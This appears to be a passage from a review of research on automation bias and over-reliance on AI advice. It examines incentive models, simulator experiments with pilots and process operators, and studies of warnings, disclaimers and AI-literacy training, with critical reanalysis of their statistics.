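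An employer can try to close that gap with pay, but this becomes expensive as the AI improves. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as AI errors become rare. In the example, the personal loss needed to keep the worker checking is c ÷ (q · d), which is 667 when the AI errs in 5% of cases and 33,333 when it errs in 0.1%. They propose planting wrong AI answers in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus to people who correct them. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants, and the employer can still truthfully warn workers that errors are common as the AI improves.

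Another reply is that she may be wrong about q. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3.3%, she would need about 89 thoroughly checked cases with no errors, or 352 for Lijo's threshold of 0.85%. A few dozen answers that looked fine at a glance are much weaker evidence. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also treats workers' misperception of an AI's ability as one factor in whether a better AI improves joint results.

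Overestimating the AI does more harm than underestimating it. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is can lose 33.5 minutes per task once the later damage is counted, while one who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses seven. It is therefore better for workers to be somewhat too suspicious, provided they act on the suspicion by checking the AI's advice. In the accuracy equation, scepticism does harm when staff reject correct advice, but if they check the advice and then accept it, they lose only time.

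Accurate statistics can also leave people with the wrong estimate of how likely an AI is to be wrong in a given case. Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest that over-reliance is often base rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is before the evidence arrives. Suppose 100 of 10,000 women screened have cancer, and the software marks 90% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy cases. It marks 90 women with cancer and 990 without, so only about 8% of marked women have the disease. A radiologist taught that the software "finds 90% of cancers" might assume that a mark is 90% likely to be right. Ten of the 8,920 unmarked women have cancer, so the chance of a miss in any one of them is about 0.1%. No single error rate describes both groups, so a course that gives only one may mislead people about each.

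### Skill

Suspecting an error doesn't help a person who cannot tell that an answer is wrong. People who are less able to spot errors also have less reason to check. If d in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.3, the value of a check at an error rate of 5% drops from 30 to 15, which is less than the check costs.

Huang and colleagues show that a small difference in the ability to detect errors can determine whether a worker checks the AI's work or accepts all of it. A little training could therefore change one person's behaviour completely and have no effect on another's. In their model, workers who are better at detecting errors may also hand more work to the AI, and in some of these cases the institution ends up worse off.

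*Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) describes a higher-stakes experiment with people who wanted to do well but lacked the skill. In the two-step design, 85 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was wrong about half the time. Forty of them received fixed pay. For each wrong answer, the other 45 lost 80 cents of a possible $2 bonus on high-stakes reviews and 10 cents of a possible $1 bonus on low-stakes ones.

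On the high-stakes reviews, people on performance pay were more likely than those on fixed pay to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and about as likely to keep their own right answers. On the low-stakes reviews, they gave up right answers more often than the fixed-pay group did. Performance pay changed how people used the AI's advice but did not make them better at recognising fake reviews. Overall accuracy was 49% with performance pay and 48% without, no better than chance.

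In a second experiment with 76 people, Haduong and Smith highlighted the words behind the AI's prediction. The gain from high stakes was no longer statistically significant. People on performance pay kept their right answers less often, and the difference was statistically significant on the low-stakes reviews. The effects in both experiments were tiny, and the researchers discarded about 75% of submissions, mostly for inattention or for using AI to write answers. This is weak evidence about clinicians, but it shows that reliance can change while accuracy stays the same.

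Knowing that an AI makes mistakes can also change how people feel about a decision without changing what they decide. Mikhaylova and colleagues report several experiments in which people became less confident after working with an unreliable system but followed its suggestions as often as before. People may well keep following the suggestions when they feel uneasy but have no better answer.

A lack of skill cannot be the whole explanation, however. The readers in the experiment by Taib and colleagues had the skill to find many of the cancers the software missed, but failed to use that skill once they had the software. Skill may also decline if people leave the work to automation, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983.

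### Memory and habit

A worker's later experience with an AI can outweigh a warning about it. Suppose the worker hears in training that the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and she gives this as much weight as 20 cases of her own, one of them wrong. After ten right answers in a row, her estimate of the error rate falls to one in 30, the break-even rate in the example. The next right answer takes her estimate below that rate, and she stops checking. An AI that really does err 5% of the time will get ten answers in a row right more often than not.

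More experience would not necessarily correct her, because she counts the errors she misses as correct answers. If the AI errs in 5% of cases and she catches 60% of its errors, she sees it err in 3%. Even after thousands of cases, she would settle on an estimate of about 3%, which is below the break-even rate, and stop checking even though checking is still worthwhile. She would then see hardly any errors that could change her mind, so she needs someone to tell her what she missed.

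Habit can have the same effect without any change in belief. A radiologist who has cleared hundreds of images that the AI left unmarked may correctly state its error rate when asked but not think of it while reading the next image. This may be why Skitka's students followed an aid they doubted.

If warnings fade in this way, their effect should depend on how many right AI answers people have seen since the course. Feedback on missed errors should slow the decline, but a longer lecture at the start should make little difference.

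### What training could change

The checking formula gives a way to sort courses by what they change.

| Quantity | Training that could change it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| q, the believed chance of error | Warnings, error statistics, most of an AI literacy course | People check or reject more advice, right and wrong alike |
| d, the chance that a check catches an error | Error practice, instruction in the job itself | People reject more wrong advice and still accept right advice |
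| c, the cost of a check | Practice in a quick way of checking, such as finding the source of a claim | People check more often, but what they catch depends on d |
| L, the loss the worker expects | Accident case studies, reminders of accountability | People take more care, which helps if they can recognise an error |

Task-specific information belongs partly in the second row. If a radiologist learns which type of tumour her software tends to miss, her q rises only for images that might show that type.

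The prediction to test is that general information about AI errors changes how sceptical people are, while practice with those errors and skill at the job improve people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′. After a warning or a general course, people should accept less of both right and wrong advice, with little change in d′. After error practice or instruction in the job, acceptance of wrong advice should fall more than acceptance of right advice, and d′ should rise. The prediction fails if a warning alone leads people to reject more wrong advice while accepting as much right advice as before, or if practice on an AI's errors simply makes people warier of everything it produces.

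## Simulator experiments with pilots and process operators

Psychologists began comparing warnings with practice long before today's AI tools existed. They put students and pilots in simulated cockpits and control rooms with an automated aid that failed at moments the researchers had chosen. Participants could check the aid against instruments that exposed the error, which a radiologist cannot do when reading a mammogram that the AI left unmarked. But like today's AI tools, the aid either flagged something or gave no alert.

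### Briefing crews about automation bias

Skitka's NASA report on the experiment with 80 students also describes a second experiment, which tested whether a better briefing or a second crew member would reduce errors. Of the 144 students in it, 48 flew four simulated flights alone and 96 flew them in pairs. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the display and solved multiplication problems. The monitoring aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. As in the first experiment, everyone heard that the aid could fail but the gauges and the map could not.

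The crews then received one of three briefings. Some were told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and others were told they had to. A third group also had to check, but first heard an explanation of automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes.

| Briefing | Wrong instructions followed (average out of 6) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "You can check" | 3.84 | 64% |
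| "You must check" | 3.31 | 55% |
| "You must check", with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 | 43% |

Skitka concludes that the explanation worked and that the order to check did not. Her averages and standard deviations support only part of this. With 32 crews per briefing, chance would not easily produce the gap of 1.25 errors between the top and bottom rows, but it could easily produce the gap of 0.72 between the two "must check" groups. The test statistic in the report is also about three times as large as these figures allow. An explanation combined with an order to check probably did reduce commission errors, but how much the explanation added is uncertain.

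*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* claims that training cannot prevent automation bias, so even a partial effect is more than one would expect. However, the task suited this kind of briefing, because a student who doubted the aid could check it with one look at a gauge and needed no extra skill to decide correctly. Skitka also does not report how often each group followed the aid's correct instructions, so it is unknown whether the briefing helped students tell correct instructions from incorrect ones.

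The briefings had no measurable effect on omission errors. Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), which appears to be the journal version of this experiment, draws the same contrast between the two kinds of error.

The attention account from the previous section probably explains this. A wrong instruction appears at a specific moment and concerns a specific gauge, so a student who remembers the briefing knows when and where to look. An unannounced event comes with no such cue, so to catch it she has to keep scanning every gauge while steering.

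Two other measures did not reduce either kind of error. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions, and they did no better than the rest. Pairs of students also did no better than students working alone. Both members of a pair saw the aid's messages, so a second person who judges the case without seeing the advice might still help. A parallel NASA study of professional pilots in pairs also found automation bias, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

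### Accountability and experience among pilots

Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied automation bias in professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The researchers made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors.

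Skitka found a similar pattern among the 80 students in her first experiment. The more strongly those with the aid felt that it relieved them of responsibility, the more of its wrong instructions they followed (r = 0.66). Neither result shows that feeling responsible causes people to check, because conscientious people may both feel more responsible and check more. Dratsch suggested making radiologists feel accountable for their decisions, but the pilots' results give little reason to expect a reminder in a course to help much.

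Flying experience did not protect the pilots either. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical article that cites the study, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. But in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners. Employers therefore cannot assume that senior staff need less training.

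### How the Berlin researchers measured complacency

At the Berlin Institute of Technology, Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues compared warning people about failures with letting them experience failures. The participants, mostly engineering students, supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, such as an oxygen valve, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a response. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

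To check a diagnosis, a student had to click on a tank, a flow meter or a graph, which then showed its reading for ten seconds. The computer logged every click. For each fault, the researchers worked out which readings a person would need in order to confirm or reject the diagnosis, and calculated

checking score = required readings opened ÷ required readings

If a diagnosis takes four readings to verify and the student opens three, her score is 0.75. The researchers treated a lower score as greater complacency. The score is more informative than decision time because it compares the readings a person opened with the readings the case required. The standard is strict because it requires a complete check every time. The researchers had told the students to do that, but at a real plant, skipping a reading is not always complacent.

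Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trace this measure to a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey with 24 participants. All participants learned that the aid could fail, but only one group encountered wrong diagnoses during training. That group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the other group.

The effect on decisions is much less clear. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test, five participants (21%) followed it. Most of them had not completed the necessary checks, so better checking should help. But five errors are too few to show whether the practice prevented such errors.

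### Protection against one kind of failure

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested practice with missed alarms. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. On the first day, the students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults without the diagnostic aid. On the second day, they trained with the aid in three 20-minute sessions. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check the system.

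For half of the students, the aid then failed to announce two of the ten faults in training. These students wrote down each fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each unit how well they had done. For the other half, the aid handled all ten correctly. In the test, everyone worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and it gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

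| | Only told about failures | Also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The researchers give only averages across all participants for the last two rows. They report no significant difference in checking and an almost equal split of the wrong decisions.

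Practice had a very large effect on how students responded to the first unannounced fault, whereas none of the briefings in Skitka's experiment had reduced this type of error. By the second fault, the students who had only heard about failures had caught up. They had presumably learned from the first, because an unhandled fault pushed the oxygen or pressure far out of range. A radiologist who overlooks an unmarked cancer gets no such signal that day, so practice with feedback should help her more than it helped the students.

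The wrong diagnosis misled both groups equally. Students in the practice group had seen the aid fail, but only by not raising an alarm. They watched the system more closely when there was no alarm, but accepted the aid's diagnoses as readily as before.

Bahner and colleagues also describe the reverse result from a 2006 paper by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which may have used the same participants as their 2008 experiment. Practice on wrong diagnoses led people to check diagnoses more carefully, but not to look around more while the aid was silent. The comparison during silent periods was exploratory. Still, both results fit the idea that people judged the aid's alarms separately from its diagnoses.

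An experiment with 23 people could easily fail to detect a modest benefit, so it does not prove that practice on missed alarms has no effect on commission errors. The evidence for separate effects on checking is stronger, because practice increased checking only where the aid had failed in training.

The previous section raised the possibility that practice on an AI's errors would make people warier of everything it produces. That did not happen to the Berlin students, so they wasted no extra effort on a function that had given them no cause for doubt. But because the effect of training was so specific, any failure left out of it remains as dangerous as before. Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of every function the aid performs.

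A breast-screening workshop built around false markers might therefore teach radiologists to examine markers more critically without improving their search of unmarked images, where Taib and colleagues found the greater harm. Modern AI also fails more on some types of case than others, and the Berlin experiments cannot show whether practice on one kind of missed tumour would help with another. Later experiments on machine-learning systems address this question more directly.

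### First and second failures

A single failure may change how people check an aid. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), trained 88 engineering students on a later version of the simulation and warned them always to cross-check the aid. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It then gave every student five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many followed that final wrong diagnosis.

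| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Everyone had received the same warning, so the difference came from experiencing a failure. The difference is barely statistically significant, and would not have been if the errors had split eight to three instead of nine to two. The second experiment in the 2012 article by Manzey and colleagues uses the same 88 students, so it does not independently support this result.

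The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Among students without an earlier failure, fewer were misled after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. This counts against the idea that each correct answer further weakens the effect of a warning, at least over two hours. Students who worked that long also kept checking, opening 97.4% of the required readings if they had met an early failure and 92.0% if they had not, with no significant decline in either group.

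The students' trust dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking stayed at nearly the same high level throughout. A trust questionnaire at the end of the second hour would have suggested that the lesson had worn off, even though the students were still acting on it.

### Checking without noticing

Students with high checking scores could still miss the error. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, 11 students followed the final wrong diagnosis. Six of them had skipped at least one necessary reading, but the other five had opened all of them. The researchers stopped the simulation immediately and asked the students what they had seen. Four of the five could not report it correctly. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it was far too low.

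Only one of the 11 followed the aid knowing that the readings contradicted it. Among the 77 students who caught the error, just four could not recall all the readings they had checked. The researchers call it "looking-but-not-seeing" when people carry out a check but no longer take in the result. Mosier and colleagues noticed something similar in pilots, who tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there.

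The first experiment in the 2012 article by Manzey and colleagues had a similar result. In it, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid and another 14 diagnosed faults by hand. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly before it gave a wrong diagnosis, which 18 of the 42 students followed. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The researchers had explicitly warned the students with the aid to check its diagnoses, and 11 of the 18 who followed the wrong one had opened every reading needed to check it.

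The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, as if something had made them stop and think, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. A course that drills people in a checklist could therefore lead to more checks without preventing many errors. Trainees also need practice with checks that reveal a contradiction, so that they learn to recognize one.

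In the same experiment, students checked slightly less thoroughly when checking took more effort. They opened 97.6% of the required readings when two were enough to verify a diagnosis. When they also had to intervene in the system to rule out a similar fault, they completed 91.1% of the steps.

### Small samples, students and few failures

The two experiments that compared warnings with practice in training came from the same laboratory and had about a dozen people per group. Each student met between one and three failures in the test, so a group's error rate often depended on a single decision per person. The share of students who followed a first wrong diagnosis ranged from about 20% to 74% across very similar simulations. These percentages are a poor guide to how often clinicians would make the same mistake, even if the direction of a training effect carries over.

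No patient or passenger depended on the students' decisions. Manzey and colleagues consider engineering students fairly similar to the people who operate such systems, but acknowledge that the students had only a few hours in the laboratory to develop habits that take months or years to form at work. The students who experienced an early failure were tested within about two hours of it, which leaves open whether they would have been as careful a month later.

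The Berlin researchers also warned all participants, so their experiments show what practice adds to a warning, but not whether the warning itself helped. The practice also came after hours of instruction in the job itself. Before the 2010 experiment, the students spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults without the aid and had to pass a test the next day. They already knew how to recognise a wrong diagnosis from the aid. An employer cannot assume that staff who attend a short workshop on AI errors know how to do this.

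## Experiments with explanations, warnings and short courses

Unlike the Berlin researchers, several other teams have compared people who received instruction with people who received none. Their participants, mostly pupils, students and people recruited online, used language models or simulated diagnostic AI. The instruction ranged from one sentence to a two-hour workshop.

### A text and a workshop for pupils

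Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned Estonian pupils in their last year of school to read one of two texts. Both described what ChatGPT is good at. The longer text also explained that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, gave advice on writing prompts (the requests a user types), and showed screenshots of its mistakes, including some in mathematics and logic. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the longer text and 0.9 minutes on the shorter one.

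The pupils then worked through eight maths puzzles meant for pupils four or five years younger. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of a real ChatGPT solution, four right and four wrong. Pupils decided whether to use the solution, and if they rejected it, they chose from four other answers. Overall, they used 52.1% of the wrong solutions.

| | Short text (17 pupils) | Full text (19 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
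| Wrong solutions adopted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right solutions rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| d′, calculated from the group averages | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The 18-point rise in under-reliance was statistically significant (p = .025), but the seven-point fall in over-reliance was not. The 95% confidence interval for the change in over-reliance runs from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. With so few pupils, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance only if the true fall was about 28 points. Detecting a seven-point fall would take about 500 pupils. The sample is also too small to establish that discrimination got worse, even though d′ halved.

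Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply put pupils off ChatGPT, because a general aversion should also have reduced over-reliance. But the confidence interval includes an 18-point fall in over-reliance, so general aversion remains a possible explanation. Another of their findings is also consistent with this explanation. Pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong solutions but also rejected more right ones, as would happen if they were simply more inclined to reject solutions.

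With these rates, the accuracy equation gives 62.5% for pupils who read the short text and 57.2% for those who read the full one. Both figures are too high, because the equation assumes two options and these puzzles had five. Pupils who rejected a wrong solution found the right answer in only 22 of 69 cases (32%), when guessing among the other four options would have given 25%. If both groups were equally good at finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, about 47% of answers were right after the short text and 40% after the full text. If ChatGPT had been right 80% of the time and pupils had behaved the same way, the gap would have doubled to 14 points.

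Pupils had little chance to apply what they had read. The text advised them to ask ChatGPT the same question several times and to request its reasoning, but they saw only screenshots and could not ask it anything. Pupils who read the full text did not feel better informed about ChatGPT's limitations than those who read the short one, perhaps because they already knew that it makes mistakes.

A workshop at a French middle school had more encouraging results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) taught pupils aged 13 to 15 for two hours about how language models produce text and why they go wrong. The pupils then practised in small groups, where they received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it on a language model, judged the response and revised the prompt if necessary.

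Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils did not know that three of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

| | No workshop (40 pupils) | Workshop (76 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
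| d′ for good and poor prompts | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Average final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The workshop may not have improved pupils' ability to tell good prompts from poor ones, since the difference in d′ was not statistically significant (p = .150). It had a clearer effect on what they did next, as they asked more follow-up questions and their judgements of whether the chatbot had answered correctly matched the quality of the prompt more closely. The gain in the final score was small.

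The prompts came from the worksheet rather than the AI, so rejecting a poor prompt is different from rejecting wrong advice. Clerc and colleagues did not plant wrong answers, so their results don't show how often participants accepted wrong advice. The follow-up questions measure checking, as do the readings that the Berlin students opened.

The comparison is weaker than a randomised one. The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, and the researchers had no measure of pupils' earlier ability in science. Their analysis also treats pupils in the same class as independent, although they share a teacher and influence each other, so the p-values are probably too low.

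The analysis excluded 46 of the 162 pupils who started. Nineteen did not finish all six problems, and 27 attended the workshop but missed the test. Only the workshop group could lose pupils in this second way, because the other group had just one session to attend. If less motivated pupils were more likely to be absent, the workshop group would have looked better even without learning anything.

The workshop combined explanation with practice, so the results cannot show which of them mattered. Pupils without the workshop scored about four points lower (out of 20) when they replaced a good prompt with their own than when they kept it. Pupils who took the workshop showed no such drop, which suggests that practice in writing prompts was useful. As with the Estonian puzzles, rejecting what was offered helped only if pupils had a better alternative.

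Pupils may not apply what they learn in one task to another, even a closely related one. In *I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*, Li, Liu and colleagues gave 19 high-school pupils a 2.5-hour lesson on hallucinations, the false statements that language models invent. Afterwards, the pupils took many more precautions when answering questions about current events, but hardly any more when looking for sources to support an argument. The researchers compared the pupils only with their own earlier behaviour, so some of the improvement may have come from doing the exercise twice. Before the lesson, all of the pupils had said they knew that language models can be inaccurate.

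This is another reason not to judge a course by a questionnaire. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played a language model being trained scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy scale (55.2 against 51.4), but not on its items about AI persuasion. In the French school, pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and attitudes did not correlate with their final scores (r = .01).

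### Warnings and disclaimers

A warning that takes seconds can work when people can see the AI's mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026) report three experiments from the University of Deusto in Spain in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants pretended to be clinicians and classified tissue samples as healthy or diseased according to whether dark or light cells were more common. They classified 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI and then 25 without it. The AI was wrong on ten of the 60, always on samples with the same 60–40 mix of colours.

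In the experiment with 175 university students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a control group read nothing about accuracy. The other two experiments recruited people online and used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often participants misclassified the type of sample the AI got wrong.

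| Participants and message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Students, no information | 29% | 19% |
| Students, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Students, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Online, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Online, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Online repeat, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Online repeat, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Online repeat, general warning but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

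Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the AI's errors works better than emphasising its accuracy, but the difference between those two groups of students was not statistically significant. Only the "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the students who received no information, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. By then the uninformed students were following more of the wrong advice than at the start, while those who had read about errors were as cautious as before. Giving people an error rate in either form may be better than giving them none. Vicente and Matute cite experiments by Kim and Song in which people accepted less advice after reading about an AI's performance, whether the message stressed its errors or its successes.

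The general warning nearly halved errors in the first online experiment but made almost no difference in the repeat while the AI was on, although both experiments used the same warning and nearly the same procedure. On average across the two, weighted by size, the warning reduced the share of wrong recommendations that led to errors by about eight percentage points, from a little under a third.

The researchers also argue that the warning in the repeat experiment stopped people from continuing to make the AI's mistakes once the AI was off. Their evidence is that unwarned participants made significantly more errors than people who had never had the AI, while warned participants did not. However, the direct comparison between warned and unwarned participants was not significant either. The difference (15% against 24%) is promising but does not establish the effect.

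Participants' beliefs about the AI do not explain these results well. The students who received no information estimated the AI's error rate most accurately (22%, when the true rate was 17%), yet they followed wrong advice most often. In the online repeat, warned and unwarned participants gave almost identical estimates (20.0% and 19.3%). If a warning works, it may do so by keeping people aware, as they decide, that the AI can be wrong, which would fit the explanation based on habit.

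The warnings caused no measurable rise in under-reliance. In all three experiments, both warned and unwarned participants correctly classified 98% to 99% of the samples on which the AI was right. This was almost guaranteed, because anyone who distrusted a correct recommendation could check it quickly and reliably by looking at the sample's colours, just as participants in Skitka's flight simulation could check the gauges.

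In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) used harder questions. Their 397 online participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question before and after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4o. One group saw a disclaimer with every piece of advice, telling them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. Other groups saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, or its reasoning without the final answer.

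The table gives the results for the logic questions where the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Version of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting the uncertain words and leaving out the answer each made people follow less advice of both kinds, as the sceptical course did in the earlier worked example. On one task, the disclaimer significantly raised the ratio between the two acceptance rates (p = .04), which suggests better discrimination, but this was one of 12 comparisons of that ratio, and chance alone could easily produce one such result. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the other task, the jar questions. None of the three changes significantly improved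 people's final accuracy on either task.

Even with the plain advice, participants could have done much better. They answered 36.0% of the logic questions correctly on their own and 46.1% after seeing advice, but would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the model had it. Their confidence also rose more after they followed wrong advice or rejected right advice than after they made the correct choice.

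Some earlier experiments found clearer benefits. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment in which Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin significantly reduced over-reliance with a short text cautioning people that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. Unlike a general warning, this text names a situation in which the AI is likely to be wrong, so people who remember it have a reason to doubt some recommendations more than others. In *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022), Chiang and Yin taught laypeople about machine learning more generally. In an experiment by Morrill and Noetel (2023), a five-minute AI literacy text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

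### Advice on prompting for consultants

The best-known experiment with professionals tested instruction in using AI rather than in catching its mistakes. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, Rajendran and colleagues studied consultants at Boston Consulting Group. According to Business Data Solutions' summary, *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with the language model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts.

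Some of the consultants developed ideas for a new product, which GPT-4 was good at. Those with access to GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work, finished 25.1% faster and produced results of about 40% higher quality. Others analysed a business case that the researchers had designed to be too hard for GPT-4. To solve it, they had to combine figures in a spreadsheet with comments from interviews.

On the business case, 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 70.6% of those who had only GPT-4 and 60.0% of those who had also received the overview. The percentages come from the summary, and an account by MIT Sloan makes clear that the lowest is for the group with the overview.

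The 11-point gap between the two groups with GPT-4 is less certain than the harm from using GPT-4. If the consultants were split evenly across the two kinds of work and three conditions, each group had about 126 people, and the gap's margin of error would be about 12 points. The overview may have made no difference, but it is unlikely to have helped much on this case.

Dell'Acqua's comment to MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends" applies to both groups with GPT-4, so it does not explain why the overview might have made results worse. Perhaps consultants who had just learned to write better prompts trusted the answers more, or used the model for more of the analysis. The experiment also had no version of the business case on which GPT-4 was right, so it cannot show whether consultants became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones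 or just more willing to accept any answer.

Later work makes the second possibility more plausible. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer displays made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, and a prompting guide could have a similar effect by making a tool easier to use. The French workshop also taught prompting, but its pupils had to judge each response before moving on, and they ended up questioning the chatbot more. Employers who teach staff to write prompts should therefore probably have them practise judging the answers too. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a newer model might solve this case, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often consultants go wrong today. But staff still meet tasks that their tools handle badly.

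### Why the results disagree

The length of the instruction does not explain the differences in results. Over-reliance fell more after one sentence about a 20% error rate than after a four-minute text with examples. The two-hour workshop changed behaviour, but it was also the only intervention here in which people practised with a language model before being compared with untrained people. The effect of its length therefore cannot be separated from the effect of its content.

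The results differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Puppart and Aru counted wrong recommendations that pupils adopted, while Clerc and colleagues counted prompts and follow-up questions. The French results do not contradict the Estonian ones, because a course could easily lead people to ask more questions without making them accept fewer wrong answers. Similarly, students in Berlin opened all the necessary readings and still missed the fault.

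The most useful explanation is how well people can do the task themselves. Suppose a warning makes people set the AI's advice aside in an extra share k of cases, chosen without regard to whether the advice is right. If people are right with probability s on their own and the AI is right with probability p, then

change in accuracy = k × (s − p)

In the Deusto repeat, people without AI classified about 97% of the 60 samples correctly, while the AI was right on 83%. A warning that led people to set the AI's advice aside in another 10% of cases would raise their accuracy by 1.4 points. But few employers would buy a tool that is much less accurate than its users. If a physician is right in 80% of cases and the AI in 90%, the same warning would lower her accuracy by one point.

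The Estonian pupils were worse off than this physician, because they did little better than guessing when they rejected a wrong solution. More suspicion could hardly help them. The readers in Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment could find most of the missed cancers on their own, so they are more like the Deusto participants.

In the Deusto experiment with students and the first online experiment, a warning reduced acceptance of wrong advice and left acceptance of right advice almost unchanged. This counts against the prediction, as it stands, that general information would change how sceptical people are without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. A warning can apparently make people better at this if they already know how to recognise an error and can do so quickly. Even then the benefit is unreliable. When the online experiment was repeated, it largely disappeared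 while the AI was on.

The formula does not fit every result. People answering the LSAT questions were less accurate than the advice, so distrusting all of it equally should have lowered their accuracy. But those who saw the disclaimer handled the advice slightly better. The disclaimer may have led them to read the argument more closely instead of rejecting it. The improvement appeared on only one of the two tasks, so it could also be due to chance.

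The content of training probably matters where people cannot easily judge an answer themselves. Chiang and Yin's warning about unfamiliar data showed people when to be suspicious, and the French workshop taught participants what to do with a response they doubted. The Estonian text covered errors at length, but its examples did not teach pupils how to find the faulty step in a new solution. Practice with feedback on each answer would teach this more directly.

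### Pupils and online volunteers in place of workers

Online volunteers may follow more wrong advice than people who know the work. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with volunteers on decisions about tutoring. When participants saw only the AI's label for each case, the tutors were wrong on 66.0% of the cases where the AI was wrong, and the volunteers on 75.5%. The volunteers also did worse than the tutors when they saw either of two kinds of explanation, but not when they saw a third kind or worked without AI. Experiments with volunteers may therefore overstate how much over-reliance a course could correct among people who know the work.

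A course could have a smaller effect on workers than on pupils, because many workers have already heard that AI makes mistakes. It could also have a larger effect, because workers have more skill to fall back on when they doubt an answer. The consultants had such skill, but an overview that did not teach them to look for errors did not visibly help them on the business case.

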